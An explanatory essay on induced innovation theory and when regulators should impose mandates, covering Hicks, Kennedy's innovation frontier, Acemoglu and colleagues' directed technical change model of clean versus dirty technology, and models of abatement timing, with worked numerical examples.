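# Induced innovation theory and the optimal timing of mandates

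## Induced innovation and the question of when to regulate

Induced innovation is invention whose amount or direction responds to prices, market size or regulation. The idea began in the economics of wages in the 1930s. Environmental economists later took it up because it bears on whether a government should require a cleaner or safer technique while it is still expensive or wait until it is cheap. Such a requirement is a mandate, a legal duty to meet a standard or use a technique from a stated date.

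In a hypothetical example, a regulator oversees coal-fired power stations. A scrubber, which strips pollutants out of the flue gas, costs $50 million per station, and each station without one does $3 million of harm a year to people downwind. The regulator can require scrubbers now, announce today that it will require them in five years, or wait and decide later. If progress in chemistry unrelated to power stations will cut the price to $30 million in five years anyway, waiting saves $20 million per station and causes $15 million in harm, a net gain of $5 million. But if manufacturers will improve scrubbers only when a mandate creates customers, after five years of waiting the price is still $50 million and each station has done $15 million of harm. In that case, announcing a future requirement looks attractive because it gives manufacturers five years to develop a cheaper scrubber and a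 market to sell it in, provided they believe the rule will survive until then.

Climate economists have debated for decades when to regulate. Sue Wing (2006), in *Representing induced technological change in models for climate policy analysis*, explains that models in which technology advances independently of policy favour a "wait-and-see" strategy of high emissions now and cheaper cuts later, while induced innovation favours an "act now" strategy. The choice matters most for a technology-forcing mandate, which firms cannot meet at acceptable cost with the techniques available when the regulator adopts it, because the regulator is relying on costs to fall.

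### Hicks's claim and Salter's objection

In *The Theory of Wages*, the British economist John Hicks (1932) tried to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour. He could think of hardly any that saved capital, apart from wireless. He argued that capital in Europe had long grown faster than the supply of labour, which made labour relatively expensive, and that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. Two other explanations did not satisfy him: that labour-saving machines only seemed more common because they cause more social friction and so attract more notice, and that the science of the previous two centuries happened to favour machinery. Hicks called inventions prompted by changes in relative prices induced, and all others autonomous. Autonomous inventions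 have no obvious reason to favour saving either labour or capital, so the two kinds taken together tend to save labour.

Hicks then divided the induced inventions again, into those that are profitable only at the new prices and those that would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had thought of them. Under regulation, an invention of the first kind makes a rule cheaper than it looked, while one of the second kind can leave firms better off than they were before the rule, a possibility economists now call the Porter hypothesis. Hicks thought inventions of the second kind were uncommon, and most likely in trades that had clung to old methods. David Popp, cited by Sue Wing, later found something similar. When the outcome of research is uncertain, a pollution tax will probably lower a firm's profits, with a small chance of raising them above the pre-tax level.

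*The Theory of Wages* also introduced the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between coal and gas is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of coal cuts the use of coal relative to gas by about 5%. If it is 2, the cut is about 20%. When the elasticity is above one, economists call the inputs substitutes, and the input that became more expensive takes a smaller share of total spending. When it is below one, they call the inputs complements, and that share rises. Hicks saw three ways substitution happens. Buyers move to goods that need less of the expensive input, firms adopt known methods that were unprofitable before, and firms search for new methods. He conceded that nobody can really separate the third from the other two, and this difficulty caused problems for the theory.

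Around 1960 W. E. G. Salter argued that the idea of induced innovation was confused. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) set out his reasoning in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*. A competitive firm hires each input until the last unit earns what it costs, so no input is ever expensive relative to what it yields. When wages rise, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whether it saves labour or capital.

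Thirtle and Ruttan regard the dispute as one of definition. Salter counted every design that engineers could develop from existing knowledge as already available, so choosing among designs was substitution, and very little remained to call invention. A plainer reply is that Salter's cost-cutting firm responds to prices because it wants to cut total cost. Suppose an engineer can work on a design that saves an hour of labour per unit or on one that saves ten kilos of steel. The firm will compare the two at current prices, and if wages double, the first design is worth twice as much as before. Syed Ahmad rebuilt the theory in 1966 on roughly these lines, with a businessman who chooses among the techniques he expects he could develop with a given amount of skill and time.

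The objection is even weaker for pollution. A firm pays for labour and steel, so it always has some reason to use less of both. Before regulation, it pays nothing for polluting the air, so an invention that only reduces pollution does not lower its costs.

### Kennedy's frontier and its critics

If research can save either labour or capital, how does a firm choose? Charles Kennedy's answer, in 1964, was the innovation possibility frontier, a menu of the combinations of labour saving and capital saving that a firm can achieve in a given period. More of one means less of the other, and each extra step costs more than the last. Kennedy assumed that the firm picks whichever combination cuts its unit cost fastest. With input prices held fixed, that cut is

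labour's share of cost × % of labour saved + capital's share of cost × % of capital saved.

Here is a small invented frontier with four research programmes on it.

| Programme | Labour saved | Capital saved | Cost cut if labour is 40% of cost | Cost cut if labour is 60% | Cost cut if labour is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | **4.0%** |
| B | 4% | 3% | 3.4% | **3.6%** | 3.8% |
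| C | 3% | 4% | **3.6%** | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| D | 0% | 5% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

As labour's share of cost rises from 40% to 80%, the best programme moves from C to B to A, and research shifts towards saving labour. This resembles Hicks's claim, but it depends on cost shares, whereas Hicks wrote about prices. A wage rise increases labour's share only when the elasticity of substitution is below one. Above one, firms cut labour so much that its share falls, and research along the frontier then shifts away from saving it. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, confirms the dependence on the elasticity with a more careful model of why firms innovate. In that model, a scarcer input attracts more of the research that raises its productivity when the elasticity is below one, and less when it is above.

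Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, works with the same trade-off and points out that the research programme a firm chooses today changes the options it will have later, so the firm should consider the whole path of future wages, not just current wages. This is encouraging for regulators because, if firms look ahead, a rule with a future start date can redirect research before anyone incurs compliance costs.

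Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus were among the frontier's sharpest critics. One complaint was that nobody had explained where the frontier came from. Economists had been treating technical progress as given from outside the economy, and Kennedy instead took the menu of possible advances as given. Another was that it was unclear why a firm would seek the fastest cost reduction this period rather than the highest profits over time.

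The hardest question was who pays for the research. Kennedy's version treats it as free. If firms have to pay for research, the cost stays the same however much they produce, so a large firm can spread it over more units, undercut its rivals and drive them out of the market. Nordhaus concluded that the competitive version works in only about one case, when "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period". Acemoglu suggests that the economists of the 1960s avoided the problem because they lacked the tools for it. Models of growth with many small monopolists, each profiting from its own invention, came a generation later.

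In *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, Binswanger (1974) included the cost of research in a model where a firm pursues two lines of research, each of which may save both labour and capital. Higher wages make both lines more valuable. With no limit on the research budget, the line that mainly saves capital may expand more than the other, and technical change can then save less labour relative to capital than it did before wages rose. Hicks's intuition therefore holds only under certain conditions, which Binswanger specified. He also concluded that real research could not produce a frontier that stays fixed over time, and that economists should drop the concept.

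Chipman (1970) was among the theory's defenders. In *Induced Technical Change and Patterns of International Trade*, he built a model in which research uses part of the economy's output, and argued that the usual alternative, progress at a constant rate for no stated reason, was open to the same objections. He granted that particular methods run out, but said that others replace them, as rayon replaced silk and nylon replaced rayon. He aimed only to explain a fair part of technical progress over ten or twenty years, which is about the horizon a regulator needs. The literature still faded in the 1970s. Acemoglu and others later revived it as directed technical change, in growth models where profit-seeking researchers choose which of several technologies to improve.

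Even after the criticism, the theory gives a regulator reason to expect that, under certain conditions, making something costly will draw research towards avoiding it. It does not give the size of the effect, which economists have since tried to measure with data on patents and prices.

### How a mandate works like a price

The textbook way to make pollution costly is a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Sue Wing describes a firm that uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as coal. The tax makes the dirty input more expensive. At first the firm switches to the cleanest profitable technique it already knows. Later, if the tax leads to research that produces better techniques, the firm can switch to those.

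A mandate has much the same effect without an explicit price. Suppose a station emits 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant, the rule allows 600, and removing the last tonne required costs $50. The owner would pay up to $50 for permission to emit one more tonne, so for that decision the limit is equivalent to a tax of $50 per tonne. An outright ban also has an implicit price, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the offender. If that comes to $10 million over the life of a station, avoiding it would not financially justify buying a $50 million scrubber.

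The rule also creates a market, because our 100 stations now need $5 billion worth of scrubbers. A manufacturer that learns to build one for $30 million can charge just under $50 million and keep almost $20 million on each sale, as long as its rivals cannot copy the design. Before the mandate, the same invention would have earned roughly nothing.

The mandate resembles a tax only up to a point. Suppose someone finds a way to remove the pollutant at $20 a tonne. Under the mandate, the station keeps the saving and stops at 600 tonnes. Under a $50 tax, it keeps cutting as long as the next tonne costs less than $50, and further inventions remain useful because it owes tax on its remaining emissions. A rule that specifies the scrubber is narrower still, since it doesn't reward finding a way to burn coal cleanly in the first place. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*,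 report little dispute among economists that flexible, incentive-based policies are more likely than prescriptive rules to lead to low-cost compliance.

A price on pollution also has to rise over time. Roger McCain's extension of Kennedy's model to pollution, which Thirtle and Ruttan summarise, treats the environment as a third input that nobody pays for. In this model, pollution in a growing economy keeps rising unless a tax or equivalent price on it rises at least as fast as labour productivity.

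### Two market failures

Harm to others is the familiar reason to regulate. A power station's owner earns the revenue from electricity while people downwind breathe the smoke, so the station emits too much. Markets also produce too little invention, because some of the benefit, called a knowledge spillover, goes to people other than the inventor. Rivals imitate the invention, and competition lets buyers have it for less than it is worth to them. Patents only partly solve this problem. If a better scrubber takes $600 million of research and saves 100 power stations a total of $2 billion, but the inventor can keep only a quarter of that saving, the inventor would lose $100 million, so the research does not happen. Firms racing for the same prize can together overspend on research, but Jaffe and colleagues cite evidence that the spillovers are larger. They describe cleaner technology as "doubly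 underprovided" because too few people want it when pollution is free, and those who could invent it keep too little of the gain.

Spillovers also arise from learning by doing, in which the cost of a technique falls through use rather than separate research. If the tenth scrubber is cheaper because its builders learned from their mistakes on the first nine, the first nine buyers paid for that learning and the tenth got it free. Every power station owner would therefore rather wait for others to buy first. A mandate that binds all owners on the same day prevents them from waiting, but it also makes them all buy the early, expensive model.

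One instrument usually can't fix both failures. A tax equal to the harm gives the right reward for removing a tonne of pollution, but the inventor of a better method still keeps only part of what the method is worth. If the government raises the tax above the harm to make up the difference, firms will spend too much removing pollution with today's poor techniques. A research subsidy alone may produce a fine scrubber that nobody has any reason to install. A column in Grist, an online environmental magazine, cites studies by Fischer and Newell and by Schneider and Goulder, among others, for the finding that a carbon price combined with research support achieves its aim more cheaply than either alone. Jaffe and colleagues would still rely mainly on the policy aimed at emissions. They also warn that extra research on clean technology may displace other research, in which case part of the apparent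 gain is only a transfer.

A regulator who brings a mandate forward to stimulate research is using one policy both to cut pollution and to encourage invention. The earlier date raises the reward for inventing a better scrubber, but it also obliges 100 stations to buy the current, inferior one. The case for an early date is weaker if the government can pay for the research directly, but an early date may be the best available substitute if it cannot or will not.

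## Growth models in which research follows the leading technology

In the models that revived the theory in the 1990s, inventors earn a return on their research through a temporary monopoly. Kennedy's frontier had treated research as free. An inventor who designs a better machine sells it above cost to everyone who can use it, so the reward depends on market size as well as prices. A large market can therefore draw research towards technologies that use an already plentiful input, the opposite of what Hicks expected.

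Daron Acemoglu first used this idea to explain a puzzle about American wages. The number of college graduates rose sharply in the late 1960s and 1970s. Their pay relative to that of other workers fell for a while, as supply and demand would suggest, then climbed steeply even though graduates were more plentiful. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, argues that the extra graduates enlarged the market for technologies that graduates use. Inventors responded by developing more of these technologies, which raised the demand for graduates. The same reasoning may explain why inventors two centuries ago, when few workers were skilled, produced machines like the spinning jenny that replaced skill.

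Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, turned the argument into a general framework with two opposing forces. A price effect encourages inventions that use scarce inputs, because goods made with them sell for more. A market size effect encourages inventions that use abundant inputs. The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger.

### Clean machines, dirty machines and a fixed pool of scientists

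*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied this framework to pollution. Its model economy makes one final good from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind power and coal power. Workers produce each input with machines specific to that input, and a fixed number of scientists improve the machines. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses a sector and is randomly assigned a machine in it. A scientist who succeeds makes the machine better by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period. The next scientist to work on that machine starts from the improved version.

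Because the number of scientists is fixed, more research on one technology means less on the other. If all of them work on coal, coal machines might improve by 10% per period while wind machines do not improve. Producing the dirty input damages the environment, which partly regenerates. If environmental quality falls to zero, it stays there, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster.

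Scientists go where the expected profit is higher. If they are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

(clean price ÷ dirty price)^(1/(1 − α)) × (clean workers ÷ dirty workers) × (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity),

where α is the share of machines in the cost of producing an input. The three terms are the price effect, the market size effect and a direct productivity effect, which arises because improving a good machine by 10% adds more than improving a poor one by 10%.

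Suppose the technology gap, the productivity of the dirty technology divided by that of the clean one, is 1.5. Wind power is then more expensive than coal power, and the price effect favours clean research by a factor of 1.5. The productivity effect works against it by the same factor, so the two cancel out (apart from a small correction for progress within the period). That leaves the market size effect, which depends on how workers divide themselves between the sectors. In equilibrium,

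clean workers ÷ dirty workers = (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^k, with k = (1 − α)(ε − 1),

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. Acemoglu and colleagues set α at one third, so k is 6 when the elasticity is 10, 1.33 when it is 3, and −0.33 when it is 0.5.

| With a technology gap of 1.5 | Elasticity 10 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price effect | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
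| Productivity effect | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Market size effect | 0.09 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| **Profit of clean research relative to dirty** | **0.09** | **0.58** | **1.14** |

When the inputs are substitutes, buyers shift to the cheaper one and workers follow. The leading technology then has more users, so a better machine for it sells more copies. When the inputs are complements, buyers need both in fairly steady proportions, so the backward sector has to employ more people to keep up. Its machines then have the larger market, and researchers work on improving those instead.

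When clean and coal technologies are substitutes, past research in one makes further research in it more profitable, a tendency called path dependence. At an elasticity of 10, one more period of coal research widens the gap by 10% and cuts the relative profit of clean research by about 44%. In the model, if coal starts far enough ahead, all research stays with coal, coal output grows without limit, and the economy ends in disaster unless the government intervenes. Economists have since looked for path dependence in the patents of car manufacturers.

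Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with an economy where scientists are assigned to the two sectors at random. When the inputs are close substitutes, the disaster comes later in that economy, because some scientists always work on clean machines. But no temporary policy can prevent it, because scientists don't choose their sector by profit and so subsidies can't move them to clean research.

### How long an intervention has to last

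If the government subsidizes clean research enough to move every scientist into it, clean technology catches up with dirty technology and overtakes it. Eventually clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, which can then stop. Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on what happens to dirty output afterwards.

With strong substitutes, meaning an elasticity of at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 here, dirty output stops growing. If clean technology improves by 10% per period, dirty output eventually falls by about 42% per period at an elasticity of 10 and by about 9% at an elasticity of 3. With weak substitutes, meaning an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, dirty output keeps rising even though nobody is improving dirty machines. At an elasticity of 1.2, it rises by about 2% per period. One reason is that better clean technology makes the final good cheaper, and dirty machines are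 made from that good.

| Elasticity, with α at one third | Where research goes without policy | What prevents a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more (strong substitutes) | To the leading dirty technology | A temporary research subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Between 1 and 1.5 (weak substitutes) | To the leading dirty technology | Permanent regulation |
| Below 1 (complements) | To the lagging clean technology until it catches up, then to both | An end to long-run growth |

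Acemoglu and colleagues match these cases to positions in the climate debate. William Nordhaus favoured limited and gradual measures. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of the economics of climate change, wanted large, immediate and permanent ones. The paper calls the view that growth has to stop the Greenpeace position. Weak substitutes lead to Stern's position, and complements lead to the Greenpeace position. Acemoglu and colleagues consider strong substitutes the realistic case, for which they recommend immediate and forceful but temporary measures.

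The scrubbers from our earlier example do not fit the table, because a scrubber makes coal power cleaner without replacing it. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which scientists can either make machines more productive or make them pollute less. A subsidy for pollution-reducing research can still prevent a disaster, but it has to be permanent, and it slows growth by taking scientists away from raising productivity. The optimistic result therefore applies much less to a policy that requires scrubbers on coal-fired stations than to one that helps wind power displace coal. Anyone who applies the model to AI has to ask whether safety techniques replace risky systems or are merely added to them.

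### What waiting costs

Moving scientists to the weaker technology slows growth for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this as the number of periods the economy needs, after the switch, to reach the output it would have reached in a single period with research left on the dirty technology. The formula is their equation 20, and it is easy to derive. When the inputs are substitutes, output in the model is

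(clean productivity^k + dirty productivity^k)^(1/k).

Let each technology improve by 10% per period when scientists work on it, and write G for the technology gap. One more period of dirty research multiplies the dirty term by 1.1^k. Alternatively, T periods of clean research multiply the clean term by 1.1^(kT). Setting the two outputs equal and solving for T gives

T = ln[1 + G^k × (1.1^k − 1)] ÷ (k × ln 1.1), rounded up to a whole period.

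With an elasticity of 10 and a gap of 1.5, k is 6, G^k is 11.39 and 1.1^k − 1 is 0.772. The bracket is 9.79 and its logarithm is 2.28. Dividing by 0.572 gives a T of 3.99, or 4 periods. If the government first waits three periods, the gap grows to 1.5 × 1.1³, or about 2.0, and T rises to 7.

| | Act now (gap 1.5) | Act after three periods (gap about 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 10 | 3.99, rounded up to 4 | 6.84, rounded up to 7 |
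| Elasticity 3 | 1.65, rounded up to 2 | 2.31, rounded up to 3 |

A period in the paper's calibration is five years. At an elasticity of 10, acting now means taking 20 years to achieve growth that would otherwise take five, and waiting 15 years to act raises that to 35 years. Growth slows more with close substitutes because output depends almost entirely on the better technology. With a gap of 1.5 and an elasticity of 10, giving up wind power would reduce output by only 1.4%, so the first improvements to wind turbines barely raise output.

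T measures only part of the sacrifice. Ignoring environmental damage, output after those four periods would have been about a third higher if research had stayed on coal. The subsidy also has to outlast the period of slow growth. At an elasticity of 10, clean technology needs a lead of about 8% before research is certain to stay on it without the subsidy. Reaching that lead takes six periods from a gap of 1.5 and nine from a gap of 2.0. It takes one period of clean research to undo each period of dirty research.

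Delay raises the cost of acting more when clean and fossil energy are close substitutes, but the difference is smaller than in the table, which holds the gap fixed across elasticities. Nobody observes the gap directly, so Acemoglu and colleagues infer it from how much fossil and non-fossil energy the world uses. If clean energy supplies a fifth of the total, the implied gap is about 1.2 at an elasticity of 10 and 2.0 at an elasticity of 3. The gap is smaller at the higher elasticity because hardly anyone would buy clean energy if it were both a close substitute and much worse. With these gaps, the cost of acting now is three periods in both cases, and a three-period delay raises it to five at the higher elasticity and four at the lower.

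Acemoglu and colleagues also simulate the best policy, using data on world energy supply from 2002 to 2006, long-run growth of 2% a year, and a disaster threshold of 6°C of warming. They mark down the welfare of later years at a discount rate of either 0.1% a year, which Stern used, or 1.5%, which Nordhaus used. The next table gives the losses from departing from the best policy, as a percentage of consumption in every period.

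| Loss of consumption | Elasticity 10, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, discount rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year delay | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20-year delay | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30-year delay | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |
| Carbon tax with no research subsidy | 1.02% | 1.66% | 1.92% | 3.15% |

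The 8.5% cost of a ten-year delay depends heavily on the discount rate. At Nordhaus's rate the cost is 0.69%, and waiting another 20 years adds only 0.1 percentage points. With an elasticity of 3 and Nordhaus's rate, a ten-year delay costs almost nothing, because even the best policy keeps research focused on dirty technology for about 50 years, so the delay forgoes only the early carbon tax.

An intervention that is temporary in the model can also last a very long time. At an elasticity of 10, clean inputs reach 90% of production within 30 years, and the temperature returns to its pre-industrial level after about 90 years. At an elasticity of 3, clean inputs take more than a century to reach 90%, even when research switches to clean technology immediately. If Nordhaus's discount rate is used with that lower elasticity, the carbon tax keeps rising for over 185 years, and the temperature rises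 for about 300 years, peaking close to the disaster threshold.

### Putting a mandate into the model

The paper studies taxes and subsidies, not mandates. The best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy. Without the subsidy, at an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the tax has to start 40 times higher. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the loss from relying on the tax alone as typically smaller than the loss from delay. Their table supports this only at the lower discount rate. At the higher rate, omitting the subsidy causes a larger loss than a 30-year delay.

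A mandate that limits use of the dirty input can replace the tax because it puts an implicit price on that input. In the model, a tax of rate τ on the dirty input multiplies the relative profit of clean research by (1 + τ)^ε. With a gap of 1.5 and an elasticity of 10, a tax of 34% is enough to guarantee that every scientist switches to clean research. A limit would have the same effect if it were so tight that firms would pay 34% above the going price to use one more unit of the dirty input. Such a limit would be drastic, since it would raise the share of workers in the clean sector from about 8% to about 74% in one period, while clean machines were still well behind dirty ones. The government could instead leave production alone and pay clean inventors a subsidy worth 17 times their profits, though this would apply to a market that is very small at first.

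Using a mandate alone is therefore like using the carbon tax alone, and adding a research subsidy would let the regulator set a looser limit. With strong substitutes, a mandate can conveniently be left in place, because once clean technology is far enough ahead, firms stay below the limit by choice and the rule costs them nothing. A rule that requires scrubbers would keep costing coal stations money, since they would drop the scrubbers as soon as it lapsed.

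The model is poorly suited to judging a mandate that the regulator announces today and enforces in five years. Patents last one period, or five years in the calibration, so scientists care only about current-period profits, and a future rule doesn't affect research until it takes effect. Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, summarises work by Greaker and Heggedal that removes this restriction. When patents last forever, future carbon taxes encourage clean research now, and the research subsidy matters less. This strengthens the case for announcing a rule early, provided inventors believe it.

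Expectations also matter when the elasticity is above 2.5, again with α at one third, because a scientist's profit from clean research then rises as other scientists join. Better clean machines attract more workers and enlarge the market. In our example, at any tax between about 22% and 34%, either all scientists move to clean research or none do, depending on what they expect the others to do. Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that the framework gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than the other, and suggests a way to choose between them that yields the lowest tax or subsidy able to redirect research. A well-publicised mandate with a single date might help scientists coordinate on the clean outcome, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

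### Objections to the model

Much depends on the elasticity of substitution between clean and fossil energy, which nobody had measured for this purpose. Acemoglu and colleagues say that estimating it was beyond the scope of their paper. They chose values of 3 and 10, arguing that clean energy should be a close substitute for fossil energy once people can store and transport it efficiently. Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2012), in a comment also titled *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, call the elasticity unrealistic, along with the assumed rate at which oceans and forests absorb carbon, and report very different results with values they consider more plausible. They also argue that even the original simulations do not support the claim that ambitious climate policy would reduce long-run growth little or not at all, and that the model gives unrealistic results when used to study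 growth itself.

Nowzohour replies that the 2012 paper discusses at length how far its conclusions depend on the parameters, but does not simulate the values its critics prefer. This answers the charge that the paper hid that dependence, but not the charge that its parameters are too optimistic. The case for a short intervention depends on efficient storage and transmission, technologies that were undeveloped in 2012, so a regulator who assumes a high elasticity is already assuming that part of the innovation will succeed.

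Scientists in the model can also move freely between sectors, so under the best policy a whole economy's research switches from coal to wind within five years. Real researchers have specialised skills, and new clean firms may struggle to raise money. Nowzohour therefore assumes that scientists who have just entered the clean sector are less likely to succeed, especially when many enter together. The switch then takes about 15 years. The best carbon tax and research subsidy both start higher than in the original model, because dirty research continues for longer and producers keep wanting to use its results.

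Nowzohour also tests what happens if a government ignores this cost and sets the policy that would be best without it. That policy makes clean research only just attractive enough, so even a small cost of moving keeps scientists where they are. The technology gap widens, the same policy falls further short in the next period, and the economy ends in disaster despite the carbon tax. Nowzohour concludes that a government unsure of these costs should lean towards stricter policy. Setting policy with some margin seems sound, but the total failure depends a good deal on the assumption that scientists move all together or not at all. Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl, whom Nowzohour also summarises, assume that each extra scientist in a sector adds less than the last. Research then no longer ends up entirely in one sector, and the case for subsidising clean research becomes stronger.

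The assumption that progress in coal contributes nothing to wind power is also extreme. Better turbines, materials and control software can serve both. If clean researchers can borrow from dirty technology, delay widens the gap by less and costs less than the worked example implies. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that they could allow some spillovers between sectors without changing their qualitative results, as long as a clean technology that is far ahead improves mainly by building on itself. This answer supports their conclusion that a temporary push can succeed, but not their figures for the cost of delay, which come from a model with no such spillovers.

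Other economists doubt that the economy would stay locked into dirty technology without policy. Even the 2012 paper includes a version in which the dirty input uses a resource that runs out. As extraction becomes more expensive, the market for the dirty input shrinks, and if clean inputs can substitute for dirty ones, all research eventually moves to clean technology. This shift may not prevent a disaster, because if private owners control the resource and people discount the future only slightly, its price rises too slowly to redirect research in time. Coal is also so plentiful that scarcity is unlikely to matter for many years. Derek Lemoine's *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* describes another way a transition can happen without policy. In its model, energy resources and the machines that use them are complements, so improving the machines in the leading sector yields less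 and less unless the supply of the resource keeps pace. Research can then shift towards the lagging sector. A regulator who expects this shift has less reason to fear permanent lock-in, but the harm done before it happens and the chance that it comes too late still matter.

Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer also question the mechanism. According to Nowzohour, their model replaces research with learning by doing, and they find that the best policy has to be permanent. This matters for mandates because they directly increase the use of a technology but only indirectly encourage research.

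Models disagree more sharply about the relative importance of research subsidies and carbon taxes. *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr, 2016) rebuilds the model around individual firms and estimates it with data on research, patents, employment and turnover among firms in the American energy sector. Clean researchers who start several steps behind must catch up before their product can displace the dirty one, which discourages them from starting and makes the transition slow. The best policy in these estimates makes heavy use of research subsidies as well as carbon taxes. *To Everything There Is a Season* (Hart, 2019) uses a model closer to the standard ones that combine climate and the economy, and finds taxes far more important. In this model, taxes alone achieve 91% of the possible benefits, while subsidies alone achieve only 36%. The best subsidy starts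 high and declines, while the best tax rises without limit.

If Hart is right, a mandate that restricts pollution works almost as well without a research subsidy, but regulators have to keep tightening it. The mandate is an expensive way to redirect research if the 2012 model is right, though regulators could expect to need it only temporarily. Under both models, the government should intervene, and research subsidies should be large at first.

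More recent theory applies the same central mechanism more widely. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) considers differences in markups, the margins firms charge over cost, in addition to harms to outsiders. Inventors pursue technologies with high markups and ignore the harms, so the market can push research persistently in the wrong direction. Acemoglu combines estimates from several studies and finds that the resulting losses can be large in energy, health care and industrial automation. *Endogenous green technology innovation and diffusion with strategic international spillovers* extends the analysis to countries that benefit from each other's inventions. It again treats the elasticity of substitution as critical to whether prices or market size determine where research goes.

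## Models of when to act if control costs fall over time

A regulator who already knows how to control a pollutant still has to decide how much control to require now and how much to postpone until it is cheaper. Climate economists argued about this in the 1990s, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published illustrative paths for stabilising atmospheric carbon dioxide at between 350 and 750 parts per million. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, objected that nobody had checked whether an economy so dependent on fossil fuels could realistically follow those paths. Their alternative paths reach the same concentrations with smaller emissions cuts at first and larger ones later.

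Economists who favored waiting gave several reasons. Money not spent on emission cuts today can earn a return. Natural processes remove some of the carbon dioxide that people emit early, so a late start allows more emissions in total. Power stations last for decades, and scrapping them halfway through is wasteful. Control techniques will also improve. But Wigley and colleagues took that improvement as given. Goulder (2004) points out in *Induced technological change and climate policy* that policy has no effect on the rate of progress in their analysis.

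Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that early cuts help make later ones cheap because industries learn from using low-carbon equipment. The long life of equipment also supported their case, since a country that starts late has to replace much of it at once and may find a strict target such as 450 ppm out of reach. The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, part of its 2001 assessment, accepts that this can justify earlier cuts in some circumstances, but adds that economists had no adequate theory of how policy affects technology.

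### Ten units to cut in two decades

Suppose a law requires firms to cut ten units of pollution over two decades, and the cost in each decade is a coefficient times the square of the units cut. With a coefficient of 1, cutting all ten units in one decade costs 100, while cutting five in each costs 25 per decade, or 50 in total. Without technical progress, the even split is the cheapest plan. The example ignores interest and any harm from delay.

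| Cost coefficient in the second decade | Its final value | Cut in first decade | Cut in second decade | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Halves regardless of what firms do | 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Falls by 0.1 for each unit cut in the first decade | 0.55 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 36.9 |
| Falls by 0.2 for each unit cut in the first decade after the fourth | 0.72 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 44.4 |

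If the coefficient halves regardless of what firms do, they should leave two thirds of the work until the second decade. If it falls only because firms gain experience, cutting early also makes later cuts cheaper. With steady learning, the last unit cut in the first decade costs 9.0. It saves 6.0 because firms have one unit fewer to cut later, and another 3.0 because the remaining 5.5 units cost less. Firms should still do less than half the work in the first decade, because later cuts are cheaper.

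If firms learn nothing until they have cut four units, perhaps because a plant has to reach a certain size before its engineers can improve it, the best plan is instead to make more than half the cuts in the first decade. A cautious rule that required only three units at first would bring the total cost to 58, more than the cost of an even split with no learning.

*Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (Goulder and Mathai, 1998) reached similar conclusions with a full model of carbon dioxide. A planner decides how much to cut emissions over time, and techniques improve either through research, which the planner also controls, or through learning by doing. Progress from research justifies moving some cuts from the present to the future, because research lowers later costs regardless of how much is cut today. Learning by doing may make the first cuts larger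 or smaller. In both versions the best carbon tax is lower throughout, because a smaller tax is enough when control is cheaper. In the two-decade example, the price on the last unit falls from 10 without progress to 6.7 if the coefficient halves by itself, and to 6.0 with steady learning.

In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, induced progress affects cost far more than timing. Goulder reports that it lowers the cost of keeping carbon dioxide at 550 ppm by about 30%, compared with 7% for a loose target of 838 ppm and 51% for a strict one of 350 ppm. He describes the change in timing as "almost imperceptible", but Schwoon and Tol write in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change* that learning by doing strongly increased early cuts in these simulations. Both descriptions may be fair, because the best first-year cut is only about 0.8% of global emissions,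 so even a large percentage change in it is a small amount of carbon.

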